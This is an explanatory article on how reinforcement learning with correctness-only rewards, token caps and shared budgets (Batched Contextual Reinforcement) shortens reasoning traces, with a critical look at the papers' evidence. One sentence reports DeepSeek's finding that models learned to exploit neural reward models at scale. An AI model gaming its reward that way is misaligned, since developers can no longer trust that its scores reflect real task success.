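# Do reasoning models learn to economise on their own? Shorter reasoning without an efficiency reward

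## What a reward for correct answers says about length

A large language model writes its output one token at a time, a token being a short word or a fragment of a longer one. Reasoning models, such as OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1, write out their working before they give an answer. This working, usually called a reasoning trace or chain of thought, can be long. Guan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Constructing Pareto Frontiers of Optimal Reasoning Termination Methods for Overthinking*, gave six open models problems in mathematics, science and programming and found that they averaged 8,281 tokens of reasoning per problem overall and 13,121 on competition mathematics. Each token takes computing time, so the length of the trace largely determines what an answer costs and how long the user waits.

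Developers who want shorter traces can reward the model for brevity, but some models come to reason in fewer tokens even when training rewards only correct answers. Why this happens, and whether it means the model has learned to manage a scarce resource, depends on the details of the training.

### From reward to update

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task and receives a score, and an algorithm adjusts the model to make high-scoring attempts more likely. In much of the earlier work on language models, the score came from a reward model, a second neural network that imitates human preferences. *Tulu 3* (2024), a report on training open language models, introduced the name "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards" for a simpler method, in which a checking program replaces the reward model. A response gets a fixed positive reward if its answer is verifiably correct and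 zero otherwise. Mathematics suits this method because a program can compare the final answer with a known solution and ignore everything before it.

Many developers add a second reward for putting the answer in the required format. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) trained DeepSeek-R1-Zero on the equally weighted sum of an accuracy reward and a format reward. The paper reports leaving out neural reward models because models had learned to exploit them at large scale. Here, "accuracy-only reward" means any reward for correct answers, with or without a format term, as long as no part of it depends on the number of tokens.

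The algorithm that turns these rewards into changes in the model is very often Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. For each prompt the model samples several complete responses, or rollouts. An older algorithm, Proximal Policy Optimization, needs a critic, a separate network that estimates how well a response ought to score. GRPO drops the critic and compares the rollouts with one another. If there are $S$ rollouts and rollout $j$ earns reward $R_j$, its advantage is

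$$A_j = R_j - \frac{1}{S}\sum_{s=1}^{S} R_s ,$$

that is, its own reward minus the average reward of the group. A positive advantage makes the tokens of that rollout more probable in future, and a negative one makes them less probable.

Suppose a model samples four rollouts for one problem. Two reach the right answer, one after 2,000 tokens and the other after 9,000, and two get it wrong. The rewards are 1, 1, 0 and 0. Subtracting their mean of 0.5 gives advantages of +0.5, +0.5, −0.5 and −0.5, so the 9,000-token solution gets the same advantage as the 2,000-token one. GRPO in its usual form also divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, which here is 0.5 as well. The advantages become +1 and −1, and the two correct solutions still tie. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that the algorithm also gives every token within a response the same value.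 Unnecessary tokens in a correct rollout therefore get as much credit as the decisive step.

If all four rollouts had been correct, every advantage would have been zero. The model would have learned nothing from that problem about accuracy or brevity, even if one solution had been ten times as long as another.

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Penalizing Mistakes*, observe that a correct answer earns the same reward at 50 tokens as at 2,000, and they blame this for traces of thousands of tokens. That explanation seems incomplete, because a reward that ignores length doesn't stop a trace from growing but doesn't give the model a reason to write more either. Length can still change as a by-product of training, since correct and incorrect rollouts may differ in length. If the failures are mostly long, training against them also discourages long responses, whereas if the successes are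 the long ones, the same reward lengthens the reasoning.

### Reasoning past the answer

Researchers have good reason to think that many reasoning traces are longer than necessary, which is commonly called overthinking. Sui, Chuang and colleagues (2025) describe models that use thousands of tokens to add 2 and 3 in *Stop Overthinking*, a survey of the early work. When they asked DeepSeek-R1 whether 0.9 or 0.11 is larger, it took 42 seconds to answer.

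Guan and colleagues measured the surplus reasoning more carefully in October 2026. They cut each trace at points roughly 256 tokens apart, had the model answer 16 times from each cut, and found the earliest cut with the highest share of correct answers. On average, 64.3% of the reasoning tokens came after that cut, and answers from the complete trace were 9.03 percentage points less accurate than answers from the best cut.

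These figures are probably too high. With 16 answers per cut, luck partly determines which cut looks best. When the researchers recomputed the share using only 4 answers per cut, it rose to 74.7%, and using more than 16 might well lower it further. The tokens after the best cut also reduced accuracy by very different amounts. On MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, they made up 78.8% of all tokens but lowered accuracy by only 1.83 points. Their share was smaller on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level multiple-choice science questions, at 61.4%, but accuracy fell by 16.98 points.

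*Stop When Reasoning Converges* (2026) gives a lower estimate using a different measure. It finds that 41–52% of tokens in five models come after the model's trial answer first matches its final answer. Neither number is the amount that a model could safely leave out. *Dynamic Rollout Editing for Reducing Overthinking in RL-Trained Reasoning Models* (2026) also marks the first correct answer in a trace, but doesn't assume that every later token is redundant. That caution is sensible because a model has no guarantee that its first correct answer is right, and a check that changes nothing may still have been worth making.

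### A penalty, a cap, or neither

An explicit length penalty makes the reward depend directly on the token count. In one version that Lee and colleagues tested, the reward is 1 for a correct answer or 0 for a wrong one, minus 0.3 times the length of the reasoning as a fraction of the maximum. A completion cap instead limits the total number of tokens in a rollout, including both reasoning and answer. Generation stops at the cap, and a rollout that hasn't given its answer by then scores zero, the same as a wrong answer.

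The difference shows up when each rule meets the same four rollouts. Let the two wrong ones be 3,000 and 6,000 tokens long, let the maximum in the penalty formula be 10,000 tokens, and let the cap in the last column be 8,000. The advantages are then:

| Rollout | Accuracy only | Explicit penalty | Cap at 8,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, 2,000 tokens | +0.50 | +0.59 | +0.75 |
| Correct, 9,000 tokens if left to finish | +0.50 | +0.38 | −0.25 |
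| Wrong, 3,000 tokens | −0.50 | −0.44 | −0.25 |
| Wrong, 6,000 tokens | −0.50 | −0.53 | −0.25 |

Under the penalty, every additional 1,000 tokens lower the reward by 0.03, whether or not they help. The penalty therefore favours the shorter of two correct answers, and also the shorter of two wrong ones. Lee and colleagues identify the preference for short wrong answers as a danger. They trained a small open model, Qwen3-1.7B, with a bonus for short correct answers and then added a penalty on the length of wrong ones. Even with this penalty weighted at 0.01, training collapsed, with accuracy on MATH-500 falling from 88.8% to 65.8% over 1,200 steps while responses shrank from 5,553 tokens to 901. Leaving wrong answers unpenalised did not reliably prevent this, since one of two runs with that setting also collapsed. Results like these partly explain the interest in methods that shorten reasoning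 without tying reward to token count.

The cap cuts off the 9,000-token solution before it reaches its answer, so it counts as a failure. Correct solutions that finish within the cap all earn the same reward, whether they use 2,000 tokens or 7,900. The reward formula is the same as in the accuracy-only column, so a researcher can truthfully report that it contains no length term, even though the cap makes some long solutions fail.

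A token cap affects training only if rollouts reach it. *Batched Contextual Reinforcement* (Yang, Ma and colleagues, April 2026) uses a deliberately tight cap, shared by several problems. Its follow-up, *Batched Contextual Reinforcement II* (Yang, Ma and colleagues, October 2026), also includes ordinary single-problem training for comparison, with a cap of about 32,000 tokens. Fewer than 10% of the 8-billion-parameter model's rollouts reached that cap, so it left most of the training unaffected.

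When the reward has no length penalty and few rollouts hit the length cap, nothing in the set-up directly favours short answers, and the reasoning can lengthen. In the best-known case, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, the average response grew during training under a reward with no length term. So the absence of a length penalty predicts neither growth nor shortening. Interpreting a report that a model became briefer "without length supervision" requires knowing the cap and how many rollouts hit it.

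### Shorter, better allocated, or aware of a budget

The boldest interpretation of such shortening comes from the April paper, in which Yang and colleagues trained models to solve three problems in one response under one cap. They write that the model develops an "intrinsic awareness of resource pressure" and stress that no prompt mentions efficiency and no reward penalises verbosity. The quoted phrase combines three claims, and evidence for one does not support the others.

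The weakest claim, shortening, is that average reasoning length falls. To establish it, a researcher needs to test the model before and after training on the same problems, with the same sampling settings and a token limit high enough that neither version is cut off. Accuracy should be reported alongside the token count, because a model can also shorten its reasoning by giving up early. The spread of lengths matters too, because the mean can drop when a few runaway responses of 30,000 tokens disappear, even if the typical trace has not changed. Showing what caused the change also requires a comparison model trained for equally long on the same problems but without the pressure under study.

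Adaptive allocation is the claim that the model uses more tokens where they help and fewer where they do not. Yang and colleagues also make this claim, saying that the model learns to match the depth of its reasoning to the difficulty of the problem. A lower average length cannot show this. If training shortened every trace by 30%, hard problems would still take more tokens than easy ones, but that was already true before training, so the model would have learned nothing new about where to use tokens. The evidence has to come from individual problems, where length should fall most if the extra tokens had not improved accuracy, and stay the same or even rise if they had.

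Better allocation could, in principle, save many tokens. Guan and colleagues calculated how few tokens would match the accuracy of full reasoning if someone could choose the stopping points with hindsight. The answer was 35.0% of the full token budget with one cap for each question, and 14.2% with a separate stopping point for each trace. No model has that hindsight, so these figures are bounds on what stopping at the right moment could save, not forecasts of what training will achieve.

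In their follow-up, Yang and colleagues show that under a shared cap, extra reasoning is worthwhile when it improves one answer without crowding out another. Their result on concise solutions "does not reward brevity by itself", they write, because it assumes that the shorter solution is just as likely to be right. This argument from incentives establishes what the training would favour, but we would still need to measure whether a particular model has learned to use reasoning where it helps or has only picked up a general habit of writing less.

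The strongest claim is budget awareness, meaning that the model represents how scarce its tokens are and uses that representation to control its reasoning. This is close to metacognition, the monitoring and control of one's own thinking. Even perfect allocation across easy and hard problems would not be enough evidence for it, because a model could recognise difficulty without tracking how many tokens it has left. A first test would hold the problem fixed and vary the budget, provided the model can tell that the budget has changed. If it reasons the same way with 500 tokens left as with 30,000, its reasoning style does not depend on scarcity. If its reasoning does change, researchers would still have to find a signal inside the model that tracks the remaining budget, then alter that signal to see whether the length of the reasoning changes with it.

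The readings also predict different behaviour after training. A model that has learned a habit of terseness will reason briefly even when a problem needs long work and tokens are plentiful, whereas a model that kept track of its budget could use the extra tokens.

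## Several problems sharing one token budget

Batched Contextual Reinforcement (BCR) changes the prompt but not the training algorithm. Yang and colleagues put three mathematics problems in one prompt, ask the model to solve them in order, and cut the response off at a token limit shared by all three solutions. A model that spends too long on the first problem may never reach the third. When tested after training on one problem at a time, with far more tokens available, the model still writes less than it did before training.

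### One training step

The experiments began with two open models. JustRL-DeepSeek-1.5B has 1.5 billion parameters and had already gone through reinforcement learning with an accuracy-only reward, and Qwen3-4B-Thinking-2507 has 4 billion parameters. The problems come from DeepMath-103K, a public set of mathematics problems with checkable answers. To make the groups comparable, Yang and colleagues estimated each problem's difficulty from the average number of tokens the starting model used on it over four attempts. They then built groups of three with similar average difficulty and shuffled the order within each group. They describe the method as needing no difficulty estimator, and the reward doesn't use one, but they did rely on difficulty estimates to build the groups.

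The prompt calls for "detailed step-by-step reasoning" on each problem, followed immediately by its answer in a labelled box. It doesn't include the cap, which was 5,120 tokens for the 1.5B model and 8,000 for the 4B, so the model can learn about the limit only through its rewards. Because the cap stayed the same throughout each run, a model could adapt by writing less in general, without tracking how many tokens it had left.

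For each group the model produces four rollouts, and each rollout earns

$$R = 2\cdot\frac{\text{number of correct answers}}{3} + F .$$

The format term $F$ is 1 if all three answers appear in the required form and 0 otherwise. Nothing in the formula refers to length. But a response that hits the cap before its third answer loses the whole format point as well as any credit for that answer. Here are four invented rollouts for the same three problems under the 5,120-token cap:

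| Rollout | Tokens per problem | Correct answers | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1,500, 1,600 and 1,400 | 3 | 3.00 | +1.33 |
| B | 1,500, 1,600 and 900 | 2, with a wrong third answer | 2.33 | +0.67 |
| C | 1,500 and 2,900, then hits the cap | 2, with no third answer | 1.33 | −0.33 |
| D | 5,120 on the first problem | 0, with no answers at all | 0.00 | −1.67 |

Rollouts B and C solve the same number of problems, but B gets a positive advantage and C a negative one, only because B wrote down a wrong answer to the third problem before the token budget ran out. These weights give 0.67 for a correct answer and 1 for reaching the end, so the training quite strongly favours finishing, even when the last answer is a guess.

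In the October follow-up, Yang and colleagues explain why they use three problems rather than limiting length with a short cap on one. If all four rollouts hit the cap on a single problem before answering, they all score zero for accuracy and every accuracy advantage is zero, which leaves no accuracy signal to learn from. They call this reward starvation. With three problems, a rollout keeps the credit for whatever it finished. In their example, four rollouts all hit the cap after getting zero, one, two and one answers right. Their accuracy rewards are 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1/3, so the advantages are −1/3, 0, +1/3 and 0, and training can still favour the better rollout over the worse.

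Grouping also makes ties less likely. If $p_c$ is the probability that a rollout gets exactly $c$ answers right, and the $S$ rollouts are independent, the chance that they don't all tie is

$$1-\sum_{c=0}^{N} p_c^{\,S}.$$

If a model has a 10% chance of solving any given problem within the space available, four rollouts on a single-problem prompt differ in score 34% of the time. With three problems per prompt, they differ 71% of the time, assuming success on each problem is independent. Grouping can't help if the cap is too short for even the first answer. According to the follow-up, it also fails if the training software discards responses that hit the cap, because the partial credit then never reaches the model.

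### The price of another check

The follow-up also works out when extra reasoning pays. The expected accuracy reward for a group is the sum of the success probabilities of its $N$ problems, divided by $N$. Suppose the model adds a re-check to problem $i$ that raises its chance of success by $\Delta p_i$. The extra tokens push some set $D$ of other problems past the cap, and each problem $k$ in that set loses its whole chance of success, $p_k$. The expected accuracy reward then changes by

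$$\Delta \mathbb{E}[r_{\text{acc}}] = \frac{1}{N}\left(\Delta p_i - \sum_{k\in D} p_k\right).$$

For instance, suppose a re-check adds 0.05 to the chance of getting the first of three problems right. If everything still fits in the budget, the expected average score rises by 0.05/3, or about 0.017. If the re-check leaves no room for a third problem that had a 0.6 chance of success, the average changes by (0.05 − 0.6)/3, or about −0.18. The re-check is worth making only if the chance of losing the third problem this way is below about 8%.

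This formula covers only accuracy, omitting the weight of 2 and the format point. With both included, pushing out the third problem lowers the reward by about 1.37, while a harmless check raises it by about 0.03. The break-even chance drops to roughly 2.4%, so the reward as used discourages running close to the cap much more strongly than the published derivation suggests.

The formula also assumes, as Yang and colleagues state, that a longer solution to one problem affects the others only by using up space. This may not hold, because the model reads its earlier solutions while it writes the later ones, and a confused first solution could make the second worse.

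They also argue that averaging over several answers makes the reward less noisy. If correctness is independent across the $N$ problems in a group, the noise variance is at most $1/(4N)$, a bound that falls from 0.25 for one problem to about 0.083 for three. They acknowledge that a shared cap can break this independence. That seems a serious limitation, since the competition for tokens that is supposed to shorten the reasoning also makes the answers depend on each other.

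The incentive to write less disappears when the trained model faces one problem alone. A longer answer no longer takes tokens from other answers, and with a high limit even a small gain in accuracy justifies another check. If the model still writes less, it is carrying over behaviour from training. That could be useful if the tokens it drops weren't helping, but it isn't a response to a shortage of tokens for the current problem.

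### Shorter answers on single problems

Yang and colleagues tested both models on five problem sets before and after training, with one problem per prompt and a limit of 32,768 tokens. AIME 2025 and AMC 2023 are American school competitions, and AIME is much harder. Olympiad contains olympiad-level problems, and Minerva includes university-level science.

| Benchmark | 1.5B accuracy (%) | 1.5B tokens | 4B accuracy (%) | 4B tokens |
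|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | 40.0 → 33.3 | 8,482 → 3,173 | 70.0 → 83.3 | 20,773 → 17,498 |
| AMC 2023 | 85.0 → 87.5 | 5,713 → 2,637 | 97.5 → 100.0 | 10,457 → 7,128 |
| Minerva | 43.4 → 48.5 | 5,413 → 2,494 | 66.2 → 68.4 | 4,576 → 3,338 |
| MATH-500 | 91.4 → 87.6 | 3,099 → 1,868 | 97.0 → 97.4 | 5,136 → 3,713 |
| Olympiad | 62.1 → 62.9 | 7,017 → 2,969 | 83.3 → 85.2 | 13,069 → 10,717 |

The reported savings are 39.8–62.6% for the 1.5B model and 15.8–31.8% for the 4B. Average length fell on every benchmark, so the evidence for shortening is good. The accuracy claims are weaker because, according to the abstract, accuracy was consistently maintained or improved on all five benchmarks, yet the 1.5B model lost 6.7 points on AIME 2025 and 3.8 on MATH-500.

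The largest gain was 13.3 points, for the 4B model on AIME 2025. AIME 2025 has only 30 problems, so the model went from 21 correct to 25. If the two runs are treated as independent, the difference is about 1.2 standard errors, well within what chance could produce. A paired comparison would be fairer, since both versions attempted the same problems. But even if the trained model solved the same 21 problems and four more, chance alone would produce a result that lopsided one time in eight on a two-sided test.

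Sampling each problem many times would have reduced this uncertainty. The April paper doesn't state how many attempts the models made per problem, but for the models its authors trained, every single-problem AIME 2025 score is a multiple of 1/30, as it would be with one attempt at each of the 30 problems. Averages over several attempts would usually fall between these multiples.

MATH-500 has enough problems for a smaller difference to matter. The 1.5B model went from 457 correct answers to 438 on it, a drop of about 2.0 standard errors. The same model's 5.1-point gain on Minerva, which has 272 problems, is only about 1.2 standard errors, so the best-supported change in its accuracy is a loss. "Free lunch", the paper's phrase for shorter reasoning with better accuracy, may still describe the 4B model, whose scores rose on all five benchmarks. But two of those gains, on AMC 2023 and MATH-500,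 amount to one and two problems respectively.

The test limit of 32,768 tokens was also too low for the untrained 4B model. Several of the example traces end near the limit without an answer, so part of the model's improvement may come from finishing problems on which it used to run out of tokens.

The averages also give a first hint about whether the models adapt their token use to problem difficulty. The 4B model roughly followed the desired pattern, with its smallest proportional cut on AIME 2025, where its accuracy had been second lowest, and larger cuts on the much easier AMC 2023 and MATH-500. The 1.5B model instead cut most on AIME 2025, where it could solve fewer than half the problems, and least on MATH-500. Averages over whole benchmarks can't show which tokens were useful, but the 1.5B results look more like general brevity than careful budgeting.

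### How the cap sets the length

The developers choose roughly how much shorter they want the reasoning to be. Yang and colleagues run the starting model on a small set of questions, measure its average output length $L_{\text{avg}}$, and set the cap by the rule

$$B \approx N \times L_{\text{avg}} \times \lambda ,$$

where $\lambda$ is what they call the target compression ratio, about 0.5 by default. A cap of 5,120 for three problems leaves 1,707 tokens for each. With $\lambda$ at 0.5, that implies an average of about 3,400 tokens before training. Elsewhere they describe the same allowance as about a third of the starting model's usual 5,000 or more, which would make $\lambda$ closer to 0.34. The exact ratio is unclear, but on either reading a human decision about length enters the training through the cap. The model works out how to write less, while the pressure to write less, and much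 of its strength, comes from the people who set the limit.

The clearest evidence for this comes from training the 1.5B model with three different caps. Each cell gives accuracy and then average tokens, again on single problems:

| Benchmark | Cap of 4,096 | Cap of 5,120 | Cap of 6,144 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | 26.7%, 2,561 | 33.3%, 3,173 | 30.0%, 3,527 |
| AMC 2023 | 82.5%, 2,135 | 87.5%, 2,637 | 80.0%, 2,701 |
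| Minerva | 46.0%, 2,085 | 48.5%, 2,494 | 44.9%, 2,875 |
| MATH-500 | 86.6%, 1,524 | 87.6%, 1,868 | 88.8%, 1,874 |
| Olympiad | 61.1%, 2,711 | 62.9%, 2,969 | 63.4%, 3,116 |

Raising the cap by half, from 4,096 to 6,144 tokens, increased average reasoning length on all five benchmarks, but only by 15% to 38%. Since the caps are the only reported difference between these runs, this is stronger evidence that the cap affects reasoning length than any comparison with the untrained model.

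The authors keep 5,120 as the best compromise. It beats 6,144 by one problem on AIME 2025 and by three on AMC 2023. On MATH-500 and Olympiad, accuracy rose with every increase in the cap. The comparison uses the same five benchmarks as the main results, so if it influenced the choice of 5,120, those results look slightly better than they should.

The trained 4B model still wrote at great length on hard problems. It averaged 17,498 tokens on a single AIME 2025 problem, more than twice the total cap under which it had learned to solve three problems, so the models had not simply memorised a limit.

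Changing the number of problems had a less regular effect. Yang and colleagues trained versions of the 1.5B model with three, four or five problems per prompt for 300 steps and tested each on single problems. On MATH-500 the average lengths were 2,185, 2,386 and 2,001 tokens, and accuracy stayed between 89.2% and 90.0%. On AIME 2025 the lengths were 5,408, 4,447 and 5,852. Yang and colleagues describe performance as stable, with accuracy varying by less than 6% and token use by less than 20%, but their results vary more than that. AMC 2023 accuracy was 77.5% with four problems and 87.5% with three or five, and the highest AIME 2025 length exceeds the lowest by 32%.

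These runs are also hard to interpret because the paper doesn't give the token cap for each run. If the cap stayed at 5,120, five problems would have had only 1,024 tokens each, and the smaller budget made no consistent difference. If the cap grew with the group, the space per problem stayed the same, and the comparison doesn't test the effect of a tighter budget. The experiment also leaves out a group size of one, which would have been the most informative.

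Neither paper reports how often the cap ended a response in grouped training. The April paper reports that format compliance passed 98% within the first 50 steps. If this refers to the all-or-nothing check in the reward, nearly every rollout was by then reaching its third answer before the cap. Yet the three-problem model from the group-size experiment, stopped at 300 steps, used 5,408 tokens on AIME 2025 and 2,185 on MATH-500, compared with 3,173 and 1,868 for the fully trained model. Much of the shortening may therefore have happened after most responses already fit under the cap. A rare response that hits the cap can still have a strong effect, because losing the format point puts it well below the rest of its group. But the explanation that the model learns to be brief because the cap keeps cutting off long responses may apply only to the beginning of training.

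### A larger model and more benchmarks

The October follow-up renames the method Concurrent Constraint Reinforcement, keeps the three-problem format and the reward weights, and adds an 8-billion-parameter model, Qwen3-8B-ODA-Math, with a cap of 8,000 tokens. In its training log, the average completion for three problems fell from 6,867 tokens in the first 50 steps to 5,034 in the last 50 of 1,000, while the accuracy reward rose from 0.142 to 0.509. If the logged reward is the unweighted share of correct answers, the model went from solving about 0.4 problems per response to about 1.5.

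The first of those lengths probably understates how much the model would have written at first, since no response could exceed 8,000 tokens. The decline fits the opportunity-cost account. The slight rise near the end, when accuracy was still improving, also fits, because the formula favours extra reasoning that produces more correct answers. But the log comes from one run with no comparison run plotted beside it, and a model that was simply getting better at these problems might also finish them in fewer tokens.

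Yang and colleagues report single-problem results on nine benchmarks, the original five plus AIME 2024 and three university-run competitions (BRUMO, CMIMC and HMMT). Average length fell from 15,336 to 11,914 tokens for the 4B model and from 13,042 to 9,891 for the 8B. Both models' outputs were shorter on every benchmark. Average accuracy rose from 75.3% to 77.7% for the 4B and from 68.8% to 69.7% for the 8B. The 4B model improved on six benchmarks, tied on two and lost 3.3 points on HMMT. The 8B model improved on five, tied on two, and lost one point on MATH-500 and 6.7 points on AIME 2025, where it went from 20 correct answers to 18.

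On AIME 2025, the 4B model gained four problems and the 1.5B and 8B models lost two each, so the net change across the three models is zero.

Some of the 4B figures also differ between the two papers. For MATH-500, both give 97.4% accuracy, but the average length after training is 3,713 tokens in April and 3,173 in October. The middle two digits are swapped, which suggests a copying error. It is hard to tell which figure is right, since the April one agrees with the percentage saving printed beside it and the October one agrees with the nine-benchmark average. A copying error can't explain the change on Minerva, where accuracy went from 68.4% to 66.5% and length from 3,338 to 3,656 tokens between the papers. The lengths for AIME 2025, AMC 2023 and Olympiad match to the token, so those results were almost certainly reused, and perhaps the model was re-tested only on Minerva. Neither paper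 explains the change, which reduces the gain on that benchmark from 2.2 points to 0.3.

### The missing single-problem run

Both papers compare the trained models with their own starting points, which doesn't separate three possible causes of the shortening: additional reinforcement learning on these problems, a tight cap, and competition between problems for the same tokens. A control run could separate them by training the same starting model for equally long on the same problems, one per prompt, with a proportionate cap of about 1,707 tokens. Neither paper reports such a run. It would also test the reward-starvation argument, which predicts that the model would learn slowly or not at all.

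Evidence from other training runs is mixed. *Dissecting Long-Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Models* (2025) used single-problem training with a small sampling budget as a baseline for DeepScaleR-1.5B, a model of the same size that had also been through reinforcement learning. Performance barely changed and outputs became only marginally shorter, whereas a reward that compared correct answers by length shortened them considerably. This somewhat supports BCR, since it suggests that a smaller token allowance may not do much by itself, but the model and set-up were different.

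However, BCR's 1.5B starting model had already come to use fewer tokens after training on one problem at a time. *JustRL* (2025) describes how that model was made from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, using ordinary single-problem training, a reward for correct answers and a maximum context of 16,000 tokens. The recipe lists this maximum under "length control", as a substitute for an explicit penalty. In the April tests by Yang and colleagues, the model's average length on AIME 2025 was 15,863 tokens before this training and 8,482 after it. Length fell on all five benchmarks, by between 28% and 47%, and accuracy rose on four of them. On Minerva, accuracy dropped from 48.5% to 43.4%, so BCR's later gain on that benchmark only brought the model back to its earlier level.

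These figures are hard to reconcile with the April paper's central thesis, that single-problem training fails to bring out efficient reasoning. Single-problem training under a much looser cap removed a large share of the tokens before BCR began, so a shared budget is evidently not necessary for shortening reasoning. Grouping problems may still shorten it further, or do so with less compute. The full BCR run for the 1.5B model took about 200 GPU-hours, while the JustRL recipe used 32 GPUs for about 15 days.

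In the follow-up, Yang and colleagues compared token use during training between the grouped runs and single-problem runs that had the 32,000-token cap and otherwise the same settings. The grouped method used 82.1% fewer tokens per step on the 4B model and 79.1% fewer on the 8B. The paper does not report the accuracy or answer lengths of the models trained on single problems. Testing those models on the same nine benchmarks would show how much of the shortening and the accuracy gain comes from further training alone.

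## How a token limit acts as an unstated length penalty

A completion cap changes which responses earn the reward, even though it doesn't appear in the reward formula. The earlier example had two correct rollouts, at 2,000 and 9,000 tokens, and two wrong ones, at 3,000 and 6,000. A cap of 8,000 tokens lowered the advantage of the longer correct rollout from +0.5 to −0.25, so training reduces its probability by the same amount as that of the two wrong ones.

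Multiplying each rollout's advantage by its length and averaging the four results gives a rough measure of how the group affects response length. A positive average means that the update favours longer responses. The average is +250 with no cap, about −690 with the cap, and about +25 under the explicit penalty from the same example, which Lee and colleagues tested. In this group, the cap therefore favours shorter responses far more strongly than the penalty does, although rollouts of other lengths would give different numbers.

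The effect is easier to isolate when all the solutions are correct, as with four that would take 2,000, 4,000, 7,000 and 9,000 tokens. With no cap, every advantage is zero. With the 8,000-token cap, the last solution earns a reward of 0, and the advantages are +0.25, +0.25, +0.25 and −0.75. The update then results entirely from the last solution's length.

### Truncation in a general reward formula

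Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Learn to Reason Efficiently with Adaptive Length-based Reward Shaping*, put caps and length penalties into one formula. For a problem $x$ and a response $y$,

$$R = C(y) + \lambda(y)\cdot S(y),$$

where $C$ scores correctness, $S$ scores length, and $\lambda$ controls when and how strongly the length score applies. Plain truncation has $C = 0$ and $\lambda = 1$, which leaves $S$ to carry the whole reward. A response that fits within the cap gets its ordinary reward for correctness, $R_0$, and a longer one gets $\rho$, the reward for a wrong answer.

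Leaving $R_0$ in the correctness term, instead of moving it into the length term, gives the same rewards if $S$ is zero up to the cap and $\rho - R_0$ beyond it. With rewards of 1 and 0, the cap then acts as a length penalty only on correct solutions. An overlong correct solution loses 1, while an overlong wrong one loses nothing because its reward would be 0 anyway.

Liu, Zhou and colleagues object that this treats long correct solutions as failures. Their alternative, LASER (Length-based Step Reward), gives a correct answer a bonus of 0.5 if it stays within a target length. The separate hard cap is 16,384 tokens, which few responses reach. If a wrong answer scores 0 and the target is 8,000 tokens, the four original rollouts earn 1.5, 1, 0 and 0, with advantages of +0.875, +0.375, −0.625 and −0.625. Training still makes the 9,000-token solution more probable, but it reinforces the short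 one more strongly.

### Are tokens within the cap free?

Yang and colleagues reply in advance to this line of argument. Their April paper calls the shared budget a constraint and says that within it "every token is free". That is true of a response that finishes. The follow-up makes the contrast precise by considering an edit that adds $\Delta\ell_i$ tokens to problem $i$ and raises its chance of success by $\Delta p_i$. Under a penalty of $\lambda$ per token, the expected reward changes by

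$$\frac{\Delta p_i}{N} - \lambda\,\Delta\ell_i .$$

Under the cap, the second term disappears as long as the extra tokens don't crowd out another answer.

Suppose a re-check takes 400 tokens and adds 0.05 to the chance of getting one of three problems right. With BCR's accuracy weight of 2, it raises the expected reward by about 0.033. A penalty equal to the response's share of a 5,120-token cap would subtract 0.078 for those tokens, so the re-check would lower the reward overall, even if the response were thousands of tokens under the cap. BCR's own reward would subtract nothing for the re-check if all three answers still fit.

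But a model can't know in advance exactly how long a response will be, and near the cap each extra token raises the risk of losing the answer. Imagine a model that always gets one problem right if it finishes, under an 8,000-token cap. Its lengths follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1,000 tokens:

| Average length | Chance of finishing, and so expected reward | Gain from the last 1,000-token cut |
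|---|---|---|
| 7,500 | 0.69 | |
| 6,500 | 0.93 | 0.24 |
| 5,500 | 0.994 | 0.06 |
| 4,500 | 0.9998 | 0.006 |

Under the penalty in Lee and colleagues' formula, each of these cuts and every further one would raise the reward by 0.03. Under the cap, the first cuts raise it much more and later ones hardly at all. "Free" is therefore a fair description for a model that already finishes comfortably within the cap, but it fits poorly at the start of BCR training, when the 1.5B model typically used about 5,000 tokens on each problem and had 5,120 for three.

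The April paper also says that a response cut off before its last answer scores zero for that answer, which "naturally incentivizes the model to budget tokens appropriately". This is an efficiency signal, even though it comes from failed answers and not from a separate reward term. The paper is therefore right that the training has no "explicit efficiency signal", but its claim of "no length supervision whatsoever" is too strong.

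BCR's partial credit softens one fault of the single-problem cap, because correct answers finished before the cutoff still count. But as Yang and colleagues acknowledged in October, the unfinished last part then gets the same credit as the good solutions before it.

### What caps do by themselves

Liu, Zhou and colleagues tested caps without any other length pressure. They trained DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, the model from which JustRL was made, on one problem at a time with three different caps. The averages cover MATH-500, AIME 2024, AMC 2023 and OlympiadBench:

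| Training cap | Average accuracy | Average tokens | AIME 2024 accuracy | AIME 2024 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 56.9% | 10,177 | 28.9% | 15,956 |
| 8,192 | 55.3% | 2,915 | 24.8% | 4,465 |
| 6,144 | 52.3% | 2,009 | 20.2% | 2,821 |
| 4,096 | 49.4% | 1,646 | 19.2% | 2,481 |

Each tighter cap gave shorter responses and lower average accuracy. Even the loosest cap reduced the average length by 71%, more than BCR achieved on any benchmark, though the responses were longer to begin with. That cap cut off more than 45% of the training responses at first and was still cutting off more than 10% after 200 steps.

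Length also fell on problems that seldom reached the cap. Only 15% of the MATH-500 responses exceeded 8,192 tokens, compared with over 75% on AIME, yet the average length on MATH-500 dropped from 5,042 to 1,795 tokens. Losing the very long responses explains some of that drop, but probably not all of it. BCR's 1.5B model ended at almost the same length on MATH-500 (1,868 tokens), with 87.6% accuracy against 81.8% for the model discussed here. The accuracy gap is weak evidence about the effect of sharing a budget, because BCR's model had already gone through all of the JustRL training.

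Many methods that claim to shorten reasoning through a length reward also train under a tight token cap, so it is unclear whether the reward or the cap shortens the reasoning. In *Stabilizing Efficient Reasoning with Step-Level Advantage Selection*, Wang, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested the cap alone by training DeepScaleR-1.5B-Preview with a 4,000-token limit and a reward for correct answers only. The model's earlier training had allowed up to 24,000 tokens. Its average length on five mathematics benchmarks fell from 5,118 tokens to 3,775. Two methods designed to shorten reasoning, LAPO and ThinkPrune, averaged 4,127 and 4,004 tokens from the same starting model, and their accuracy was within half a point of that achieved with the cap alone.

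Accuracy rose from 52.4% to 53.6%, but this gain is doubtful. The researchers chose the checkpoint by its combined score for accuracy and length on AIME 2024, one of the five benchmarks. Accuracy on AIME 2024 rose by 5 points, while the average over the other four rose by only 0.3. The tests also cut responses off at 8,000 tokens, which probably made the wordier starting model miss some problems it would otherwise have solved.

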